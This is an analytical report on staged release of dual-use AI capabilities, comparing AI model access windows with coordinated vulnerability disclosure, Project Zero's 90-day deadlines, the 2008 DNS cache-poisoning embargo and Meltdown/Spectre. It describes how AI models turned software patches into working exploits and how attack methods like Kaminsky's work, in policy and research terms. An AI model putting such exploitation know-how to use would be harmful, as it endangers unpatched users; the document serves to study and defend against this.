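# Staged release of dual-use AI capabilities: lessons from cybersecurity and biosecurity

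## What staged release means and why a delay can help defenders

Staged release means giving people access to a finding or a model in steps, some before others. A company that trains an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws has three broad options. It can release the model to everyone, keep it from everyone, or stage the release by giving it first to the people who repair software and later to the public. The practice is older than AI, as security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before telling the public. Biologists have also argued for years over whether to publish work that could help someone start an epidemic.

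AI companies faced the choice repeatedly in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations but not to the public, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a model that its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are exploitable. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave it first to a small number of approved customers because of worries about misuse.

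Such models are dual-use, meaning that the same capabilities can be used for protection or harm. A model that finds a security flaw in the code of a hospital's booking system does the same work for the hospital's engineer as for an extortionist. The engineer and the extortionist differ in what they must then do with the flaw and how long that takes.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Suppose that Folio, a fictional program for reading documents, mishandles very long titles, so that a document with a carefully built title can run commands on the reader's computer. The mishandling is the vulnerability, and the document is an exploit.

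The flaw in Folio is a zero-day as long as no fix exists. Usage varies a little. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, reserves the word for flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, while *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses it for flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. The lack of a fix is what matters for questions of timing.

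A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, such as an update that makes Folio cut long titles short. Patch adoption is the share of affected systems on which users have installed the patch. If 700 of a firm's 1,000 laptops have the new Folio, adoption is 70%. The other 300 are in what Xiao and colleagues call the patch gap, meaning the flaw is public but they still have it.

In an embargo, those told of a finding early agree to stay silent until a set date. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that package the Linux operating system, so that they could prepare patches for a flaw named "Dirty Frag" together. A controlled window is the period in which only chosen defenders have the finding or the model. If Folio's maker gets a flaw-finding model on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 May, the controlled window is those two months. *Beyond Glasswing*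 (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses a related term, "adaptation buffer", for the time between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability. An adaptation buffer is slightly different because it can pass without any defender having access.

### Two paths of unequal length

The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait while users install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic study of when to release AI models, make this difference in length their premise. An attacker can stop as soon as something works. A defender also has to keep the product running for everybody who depends on it. (They use "embargo" for withholding a model from both sides, which is not the sense above.)

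Cutting testing to release a patch sooner is risky. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world. After a patch comes out, the administrators who run the software have to test it again on their own systems and find an hour when they can take those systems offline. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* adds that a vulnerability report protects nobody until a fix is running in production.

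Organisations are slow to install patches, and they recently became slower. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI does not explain the slower patching.

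Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, tracks the same problem over time. 28 days after a flaw entered that list, 35% of the affected instances were still open, and about 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. These figures count days from the listing, so they are not directly comparable with Verizon's median. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied data to Verizon and sells products in this area. Abbasi's explanation is that defenders closed more vulnerabilities than ever, but the number to close grew faster. Industrial plants are slower still. IAPS cites a survey of 150 respondents in which only 15% of organisations patched their control systems at least monthly.

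Attackers can also find a flaw after the patch comes out, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one to see what changed. This used to be slow, specialised work. WannaCry, the malware that spread through unpatched Windows machines in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix.

Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens the work of turning a patch into an exploit. They gave the model Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. It produced working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users, so an attacker could have started before anyone had an update to install. On Windows, where the source code is secret, the model built eight more exploits from 21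 patches, at about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a fast system by industry standards, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices.

These were a company's tests of its own model, and the Firefox tests ran on the standalone engine, without the browser's other defences. A real attacker would also have to pick targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but the step that used to need the scarcest expertise took only hours.

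Records of real attacks support the same conclusion, but they cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average used a flaw a week before its patch came out. In 2018 the mean was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Just Security reports that exploited flaws have historically made up 5 to 6% of all discovered vulnerabilities, so the typical flaw is not attacked a week before its patch. For those that are, a head start given to defenders at discovery comes too late, because an attacker found the flaw first.

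### One flaw, two calendars

To see what a head start changes, suppose Folio has a million users and an AI company has a model that can find the flaw in a day. After finding the flaw, Folio's maker needs 13 days to ship a tested patch. As in Landolt and colleagues, assume that an equal share of users installs the patch each week and that everyone has it after 63 days. This assumption favors the defender, because the 63 days come from an industry average, which implies that some users take longer. An attacker with the model needs one day to write an exploit after getting either the flaw or the patch. An attacker without the model can find the flaw only by studying the patch, which takes 30 days.

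| | Everyone gets the model on 1 March | Folio's maker gets it on 1 March, everyone else on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Maker finds the flaw | 2 March | 2 March |
| Attacker has a working exploit | 3 March | 14 April |
| Maker ships a tested patch | 15 March | 15 March |
| Users with the patch when the exploit appears | none | 48% |
| Last user installs the patch | 17 May | 17 May |

The maker does the same work on the same days in both columns. With same-day release, all one million users are exposed for 12 days, then a shrinking share of them for another nine weeks, for a total of 43.5 million user-days. With the head start, exposure begins on 14 April for about half the users and falls to zero by 17 May, for a total of roughly 8.6 million user-days.

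In this invented example, the benefit of staged release also depends on when the window closes. If everyone gets the model on 15 March, the day the patch ships, the attacker works out the flaw from the patch by the next day, and exposure rises back to about 30 million user-days. A window that closes when the patch ships leaves out the time users take to install it, which is the slowest step for defenders.

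All of this depends on three conditions that Landolt and colleagues give for ordinary disclosure of flaws. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and users must have time to update before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit. If any of these conditions fails in the Folio example, the gap between the columns narrows. A fourth condition is that Folio's maker must be among the chosen defenders.

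Delay also has drawbacks that a count of user-days omits. Ee and Kraprayoon list three: useful models reach the public later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and some organisations have the capability while others do not.

### What can be staged

The Folio flaw is the simplest thing to stage because it is a single finding with a known fix. The holder knows that the maker has to act first, then the users, and can tell roughly when they have done so. Once nearly everyone has the patch, publishing the details gives attackers little and may teach other programmers something. The delay therefore has a natural length, even if people disagree about what it is.

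Staged release is harder when a finding has no fix. IAPS notes that industrial sites often run old systems whose developers no longer issue patches, so flaws found there never get repaired. Flaws in processors can be nearly as hard to fix, since the affected hardware may stay in service for decades, and a head start mostly gives defenders time to develop workarounds. The problem can be more basic in biology, because nobody can patch the human body against a newly described way of making a virus spread. Delay may still help if someone uses the time to build a vaccine or a screening system. But publication may never become safe, and then the question is whether to publish at all, and to whom, rather than how long to wait.

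A general capability, such as a model that finds flaws, differs from both because it keeps producing new findings. Once the flaw in Folio is fixed, the same model can search for flaws in the next program or the next version of Folio. Landolt and colleagues therefore describe the defender's advantage as a gap in capability, whereas ordinary disclosure creates a gap in information. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it and cut off their access, which nobody can do with a published fact. The developer has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

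How much early access to a general capability helps defenders depends partly on whether they can exhaust the supply of serious software flaws. IAPS expects a "discovery boom" as models uncover flaws that have accumulated over years. If the number of flaws is finite and one generation of models can find most of them, defenders with early access could fix the worst ones before attackers get the same tool. If programmers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them, or each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need another head start with every release.

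### How a window ends

Some delays end on a fixed date. The policy paper *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested that AI developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days with a new tool to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. A fixed date is easy to state and check, and it puts pressure on whoever has to write the patch, but it may come before the patch is ready.

Other windows end when a condition is met. Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of Mythos's class widely, but only after progress on safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Folio's maker might instead wait until adoption reaches 90%. A condition tracks the danger more closely than a fixed date does, but somebody has to judge when it is met. If only the developer judges, outsiders have little information for checking the decision,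 and if nobody can meet the condition, the capability is withheld permanently.

A delay can also end before the date or condition a developer has chosen, because someone leaks or catches up. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Kim's five-day embargo on Dirty Frag lasted a few hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw, and no Linux distribution had a patch ready. Access to a model can also leak. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Rivals may also catch up without a leak. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the most advanced ones, and IAPS estimates a lag of about seven months for Chinese models. These are estimates of general ability, and the lag in any one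 skill could be shorter or longer.

### The cases

The nine cases that follow are ordered roughly from most to least settled. Four come from biology or from computer security before the current AI models: the 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws; the industry-wide embargoes over a 2008 flaw in the internet's address system and over the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre; the leaks from Microsoft's partner programme and of EternalBlue, an exploit that a US intelligence agency had kept for itself; and the fights over publishing work on H5N1 bird flu and a botulinum toxin. A fifth, in which researchers used AI to design proteins that got past the screening of DNA orders, involves both biology and AI. The other four concern AI models: OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's access tiers for verified defenders, and the US government's 30-day review together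 with the suspension of Claude Fable 5. In each case, someone held a dual-use finding or tool and had to decide who would get it first. The cases differ in whether a fix existed, what defenders could do with the time, and whether the holder or someone else ended the delay.

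## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and the 90-day deadline

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes. It is the most established form of staged release, and its best-known deadline is 90 days. The practice grew out of a dispute over whether researchers should keep flaws secret or publish them immediately.

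### Secrecy against full disclosure

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports of software flaws to the makers. CERT/CC generally did not publicise a flaw until a patch existed, and many researchers suspected that makers were taking advantage of this to leave flaws unfixed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post full details of a flaw, often with a working exploit.

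Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers often knew the flaws already, so secrecy kept only the users ignorant. A user who hears of a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature. Supporters also thought that only public embarrassment would get software makers to spend money on patches.

Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, made the opposite case in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. That year, worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through flaws that researchers had publicly described. Patches existed, but many administrators had not installed them. Culp argued that publishing step-by-step instructions armed people who could not have worked out the attacks alone.

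Most of this was a disagreement about facts. If attackers usually know a flaw already, publishing it costs little, and if makers patch promptly without pressure, publishing it gains little. On the second point, Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, sides with the researchers. Its members had earlier spent more than a decade letting makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. (The team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that open-ended arrangement, though the term now usually covers reports with a deadline too.)

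A deadline gives each side part of what it wanted. The maker gets time to write a patch before the flaw becomes public, and the researcher can still publish if the maker does nothing.

### The deadlines and their exceptions

CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000 that applies whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or the repair requires changing a shared technical standard. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to makers, allows 120 days. Since 2022 it has allowed only 30 to 90 days, depending on severity, when a maker's first patch did not fully fix the flaw.

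Google founded Project Zero in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, and has since changed what happens around the deadline several times.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | After the fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| 2015 | The same, with up to 14 extra days if the maker commits to a patch date |
| 2020 | On day 90, even if the fix came earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
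| 2025 | As in 2021, but Google announces within about a week that a report exists |

The 14-day grace period followed a public dispute. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), Google had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed the deadline. Google Project Zero describes one case in which a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

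Google made the 2020 change to get patches out sooner. A maker that wanted to give its users time to update before publication could ship the patch on day 40, leaving them 50 days. Willis (2021), who announced the next change for the team, reports that patch development did not speed up much and that makers still feared publication before most users had updated. Google therefore split the period into 90 days for writing the patch and 30 for installing it, a policy known as "90+30". Any grace period the maker uses is deducted from the 30 days, so a flaw fixed on day 100 still becomes public on day 120. Willis concedes that without the technical details, defenders find it harder to judge how urgent a patch is or to check that it works.

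Google gives vendors seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using, and may allow three more. It lists only 10 extensions beyond its rules in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

The 2025 trial addresses a delay that the earlier rules did not cover. For example, if a chip company fixes a flaw in its graphics driver, phones that use the chip stay vulnerable until their makers include the fix in their own updates. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Google now publishes the name of the company that received the report, the affected product, and the dates of the report and its deadline, so that phone makers know to ask. It withholds anything it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

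Google could instead tell the phone makers privately, but by default it refuses requests to do so. Google Project Zero says that sharing reports under embargo has increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches and led to inconsistent rules about whom to include. Willis accepts that the announcements may create unwelcome noise for makers who have no downstream companies to alert. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), wrote that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. He thought that holding Google's own products to the same standard was critical to the team's credibility.

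### Why the best deadline lies between zero and infinity

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) turned the argument for deadlines into an economic model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software maker then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the maker more, but users bear most of the harm from attacks on unpatched software. Because the maker bears only the part that reaches it through lost sales and reputation, it patches later than would be best for everyone if left alone. Publishing the flaw makes attacks more common until the patch arrives, which makes delay more expensive for the maker.

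Let τ be the day the maker ships the patch and T the day of publication. C(τ) is the cost of developing the patch, which falls as the maker takes longer, and L(τ, T) is what users lose to attacks. The maker bears a share λ of that loss, between 0 and 1, and picks τ to minimize C(τ) + λL(τ, T). The planner picks T to minimize C(τ) + L(τ, T), knowing how the maker will respond.

A simplified example with invented numbers, using the fictional document reader Folio, can show how this works. Developing a patch in τ days costs Folio's maker $3.6 million divided by τ. While the flaw is secret, users lose an average of $1,000 a day to attackers who found it themselves. Once it is public, they lose $9,000 a day until the patch ships. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it ships. The maker bears one-ninth of the users' losses.

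| Publication | Patch ships | Development cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 60 | $60,000 | $540,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Never | Day 180 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |

Without a deadline, the maker takes 180 days to ship a patch because users bear most of the cost of the delay. If the deadline is between 60 and 180 days, the maker ships on the deadline. If it is shorter than 60 days, the maker misses it rather than pay for a faster patch, and users are exposed in the meantime. In this example, a deadline 30 days too long costs an extra $10,000, and one 30 days too short costs an extra $240,000.

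If better tools cut the cost of developing a patch to a quarter, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. If the maker bore all the losses, it would release the patch on day 60 even without a deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw widely, users lose nearly as much before publication as after it, so secrecy protects few people. Google's seven-day rule follows this reasoning. Arora and colleagues also show that a longer period does not always produce a better patch.

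The least realistic assumption is that everyone installs the patch at once. The discussion paper *Network Security* starts from the observation that an update protects only those who install it, while disclosure helps attackers work out the flaw. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who chooses whether to search for zero-days. In that model, releasing an update discloses the flaw, and can be the best policy only when searching takes the attacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update may point attackers to a flaw they would never have found.

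AI makes searching for flaws easier, so this result seems to strengthen the case for disclosure. Landolt and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same model, that as the effort of searching approaches zero, the attacker finds the flaw with or without disclosure and careful timing no longer gives the defender a head start. Both conclusions can be true, since disclosure may be right even when it gives defenders little extra time.

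### Evidence that deadlines speed up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to estimate how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure raised that likelihood nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors.

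This is fairly good evidence that publicity gets makers to act. It is weaker evidence for deadlines, because the study measured the effect of publication itself, and a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication. The study also did not randomly assign flaws to early or late disclosure, so the published flaws could have differed in ways it did not measure.

Schoen (2022) analysed 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. The average time to fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Of the fixed flaws that had a 90-day deadline, 84% were patched by day 90 and another 10% during the grace period. Linux averaged 25 days, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule slowed its fixes.

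Google Project Zero reports that, from its founding to July 2025, it published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and that another vendor began releasing security updates twice as often.

The comparison with the open-ended years before 2014 favours deadlines, but Google had no control group. Schoen warns that the samples are small, and that changes in which products the researchers chose to study could move the averages as much as changes in the makers' behaviour. Makers may also put Project Zero's reports ahead of others because they trust the team and know that it will publish. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have done this at the expense of reports without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving engineers off other flaws, in which case the average flaw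 may have seen a smaller improvement than those Project Zero reported.

### Rescorla's doubt

All of this assumes that finding and repairing flaws makes software safer. Eric Rescorla questioned that in his 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* Repairing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If a program contains many flaws, removing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Meanwhile, disclosure reveals the flaw to every attacker, and many users install the patch late or never.

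Rescorla studied how often people found flaws in four operating systems. If the supply of flaws were running down, the rate of discovery should have fallen as the software aged. According to Landolt and colleagues, he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improved software quality.

Andy Ozment replied in 2005 that people find the same flaws too often for the argument to hold. By his count, Microsoft's security bulletins credited separate finders for just under 8% of flaws. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of reports on the operating system OpenBSD. They separated flaws present in the code at the start of the period from those programmers added later. Reports of the original flaws did become rarer, although people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of them.

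OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so this may be close to a best case. Still, it shows that the number of flaws can fall if programmers stop replacing the ones that get fixed. Another reason to publish, according to Google Project Zero, is that public research on how attacks work leads to changes that remove whole classes of flaws. Rescorla's calculation leaves out that benefit, but the value of finding a single flaw still depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it.

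### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give quite different rates of rediscovery. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained data on about 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had built them, and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. For a typical stockpile, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

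In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. RAND could see a rediscovery only when it became public, so it missed flaws that another government or criminal group had found and kept secret, while Herr and colleagues could see private duplicates in the makers' records. The flaws also differed, because a group that builds exploits for secret use has reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, whereas hundreds of people search Chrome for flaws to earn rewards, often with similar tools. The RAND rate is probably a better guide to obscure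 flaws, and the higher rate from Herr and colleagues is probably a better guide to flaws in popular, heavily inspected software.

If the risk is the same every day, a yearly rediscovery rate of r gives a 1 − (1 − r)^(d/365) chance of rediscovery within d days. The first two rates below come from the studies, using the top of Herr and colleagues' range. The last two are hypothetical, for a world in which many people search for vulnerabilities with capable AI models.

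| Yearly rate | Within 45 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 16% | 20% |
| 95% | 31% | 52% | 63% |

At the RAND rate, 90 days of silence looks safe for one flaw but less safe for a large batch. If rediscoveries are independent, someone with 100 open reports would have about a three-in-four chance that somebody rediscovers at least one flaw within 90 days. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 95%, even a single flaw is more likely than not to have a second finder before the deadline. The second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that an attacker has it.

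The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. Herr and colleagues found that the rediscovery rate for Android reached about 20% within 90 days, far above the 5.4% in the table, and hardly rose after that. People seem to find the same flaw at around the same time, perhaps because they are using the same new tool or examining the same new code. If that is the reason, releasing a new AI model to many people at once could cause a similar cluster of rediscoveries.

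### The 90 days in 2026

Attackers have become much faster since Google chose its deadline. Mandiant, the security company behind *M-Trends 2026*, found that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to minus seven, passing through 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. The trend is probably real, but the mean is sensitive to outliers. Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from its 138 flaws for 2023, and including them raises that year's mean from five days to 47.

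The evidence on AI-assisted rediscovery is thinner. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents let many people find the same flaw independently and with little effort, which would push the real rate towards the bottom of the table. The Linux flaw Dirty Frag, whose planned five-day embargo lasted only hours, fits that argument, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

Patch analysis is better documented, and it weakens the 30-day part of Google's rule. Google Project Zero had long held that attackers study patches and quickly recover the details that a maker tries to withhold. The 30 days were useful mainly against attackers who lacked the skill or patience to do this. Anthropic's tests, in which a model built exploits from Firefox patches within hours, suggest that there are now fewer such attackers. In open-source browsers, attackers can study a fix even before it is released. Schoen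 found that fixes appeared in the public code an average of 37 days before the release that delivered them to users, and 61 days before it for WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser.

The same tests weaken Google's defence of publishing unpatched flaws. Google Project Zero argues that this barely helps attackers in the short term, because a report usually covers only one step of an attack and the rest takes substantial work. It also argues that anyone able to do that work could have found another flaw anyway. The argument was reasonable when the work needed rare expertise, but it becomes less convincing as models can do more of the work.

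Makers, however, are not fixing vulnerabilities much faster than they were five years ago. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker for the 2025 trial, listed 107 reports from 2026 as of 3 November. Makers had closed 57 of them in a mean of 48 days (median 42), compared with Schoen's mean of 52 days for 2021. Another 44 were still open within their deadline, so the 2026 averages leave out some slow fixes. The remaining six had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

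The tracker was also meant to show how long fixes take to reach people's devices. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the date the fix first reached a user's device is unknown.

Proposals to shorten the deadline predate the current AI models. In 2021 Willis expected to move to 84 days plus 28 in 2022 and to keep reducing both periods, but Google still used 90 days in November 2026. Another reader commenting on Schneier on Security argued in 2025 that 90 days may have become too long, because AI can find a flaw by studying its patch, and similar flaws often exist elsewhere in reused code.

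The tracker gives a rough idea of a shorter deadline's effect. Of the 57 closed reports, 21 took longer than 60 days and 28 took longer than 45. Some makers would have worked faster under a shorter deadline, as Arora and colleagues' model predicts, but others would have missed it and left their users with a public flaw and no patch. FreeType, which makes font-display software, closed each of its four reports within four days, while Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took between 84 and 101 days. A deadline short enough to put pressure on FreeType would be far too short for Imagination, which suggests setting different deadlines for different kinds of product.

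## Industry-wide embargoes: the 2008 DNS flaw, and Meltdown and Spectre

The 90-day deadline suits disputes between one researcher and one software maker. Looking back on Meltdown and Spectre, Art Manion of CERT/CC told the US Senate that such cases are largely solved, but that cases involving many makers are not (Manion, 2018, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*). The problem is older than those two flaws. When a flaw affects many companies' products, the first company to ship a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against the other companies' products. The companies therefore need an embargo, but any company that joins it could leak the flaw.

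### The DNS flaw

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. An internet provider runs a server called a resolver, which looks up addresses for customers and stores each answer for a set time. In cache poisoning, an attacker tricks the resolver into storing a false address for a name, so that customers who look up that name go to the attacker's site.

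To do this, the attacker has to send a forged reply that arrives before the real one and carries the right transaction number, out of 65,536 possible values. An attacker who failed used to have to wait for the stored answer to expire before trying again.

In early 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around the wait while trying to speed up video streaming, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). The attacker makes the resolver ask for nonexistent names, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver has no stored answers for these names, so each request starts a new race. The forged reply also includes a false address for the server in charge of all of example.com, and the resolver stores that address too. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as 10 seconds.

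An attacker who gets 100 guesses in each race needs about 454 races for an even chance of winning at least once. Those races take 15 months at one a day, or nine seconds at 50 a second.

The fix made the resolver also vary its port, a number attached to each outgoing request, among roughly 16,000 choices. The forger now has to guess both numbers, which gives about a billion combinations. In the same example, the forger needs 41 hours of continuous flooding for an even chance of success. The patch made the attack much slower but left the weakness in the design of DNS.

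### From Redmond to the patches of 8 July

Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, who ran the nonprofit behind the most widely used DNS software. In *DNS*, written for Microsoft, O'Connor (2008) said that every maker of DNS servers had the same problem and none could fix it alone. On 31 March, 16 experts and vendors met at Microsoft's offices in Redmond. Santa Clara Magazine reports that some came from as far away as Finland and that many did not know why they were there. The group chose the fix, agreed to release the patches on 8 July and planned to reveal the details at Black Hat, a security conference in early August.

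CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors. *Responsible Disclosure*, CERT's case study (Faber, 2008), describes two rounds of messages. In the first, CERT/CC asked which vendors had written their own DNS software but gave no details. It explained the flaw and the timetable in the second.

The flaw stayed secret for the 14 weeks between the meeting and the patches. The group had deliberately picked a fix that would hide the exact flaw. Random ports make every kind of forged reply harder, so an attacker who studied the patch would learn that forgery was the problem but not how Kaminsky got unlimited attempts.

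### The leak of 21 July

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days after the patches were released. This left administrators unable to judge how serious the danger was, yet they had to alter a system on which their whole organisation depended, using a patch that did not work properly with some firewalls. Some researchers suspected he was seeking publicity before a conference talk. Kaminsky privately briefed two of the sceptics, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced both.

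Halvar Flake, a German researcher, thought open speculation would protect people better than silence. He read some basic material on DNS and published a guess about the flaw. Ptacek's company, Matasano, had prepared a post for the day of the conference and published it by mistake, confirming Flake's guess. Matasano took the post down, but copies had already spread. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* reproduces Ptacek's apology.

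Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, objected to calling this a leak. He thought Flake had got 95% of the attack right, and that someone who knew DNS well would soon have corrected the rest. If he was right, the attack would have become known within days whatever Matasano did. The public announcement of a grave flaw, and a patch that pointed to forged replies, had been enough for a skilled outsider to work out most of the attack within 13 days.

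Metasploit, a project that builds sample attacks for testing, had a working exploit on 23 July. CERT confirmed real attacks on 30 July. An early attack took over some of AT&T's servers and showed their users a fake Google page with the attacker's advertisements.

### How many had patched

Austria's national response team could track patching because its parent organisation ran the servers for addresses ending in .at and could see which resolvers varied their ports, as patched ones did. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, found that about two thirds of busy Austrian resolvers were still unpatched on the day of the leak. Large internet providers had patched faster, so the unpatched resolvers handled only about half of all queries. A week later, an update to *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl, 2008) put the unpatched share at 62%.

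Other measurements differ because they cover different people. *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* (Vamosi, 2008) gives figures from Kaminsky's test page, whose visitors were worried enough to check. Faber used records of network traffic.

| Still vulnerable | At or soon after release | Late July | Early August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Kaminsky's test page | 86% (8–13 July) | 52% (24 July) | no figure |
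| Busy Austrian resolvers | no figure | 66% (21 July), 62% (27 July) | no figure |
| Servers in Faber's data | 62% | no figure | 25% |

Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough and that the leak allowed attacks before patching had finished. In his data, the share of servers that were vulnerable fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and eight in each week after that. At that pace, about 43% were vulnerable when the first exploit appeared, and roughly 26% would have been on the date planned for releasing the details. The leak therefore exposed about one server in six that would have been patched by the planned date.

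Calling the window "enough" is generous, though, because a quarter of the servers would still have been unpatched when it closed. eWeek's *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* reports that among operators who had not patched, more than 45% cited a lack of staff or other resources, and 30% had not heard of the flaw. This suggests that many were not merely slow, so another month of secrecy would probably have done little for them.

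There is also little sign that the leak frightened people into patching. The servers Faber tracked kept improving at the same weekly rate, and in Austria the share of servers with the patch rose only from 15% to 20% in the six days after the leak.

### The processor flaws

Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre let a program use those traces to infer the contents of memory it should not see, such as passwords or encryption keys. The danger is greatest on cloud servers, where different customers' programs share a processor.

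Because the flaws were in the hardware, protection generally required changes to both the operating system and the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions. Manion testified that fully repairing most of the flaws would require redesigned processors.

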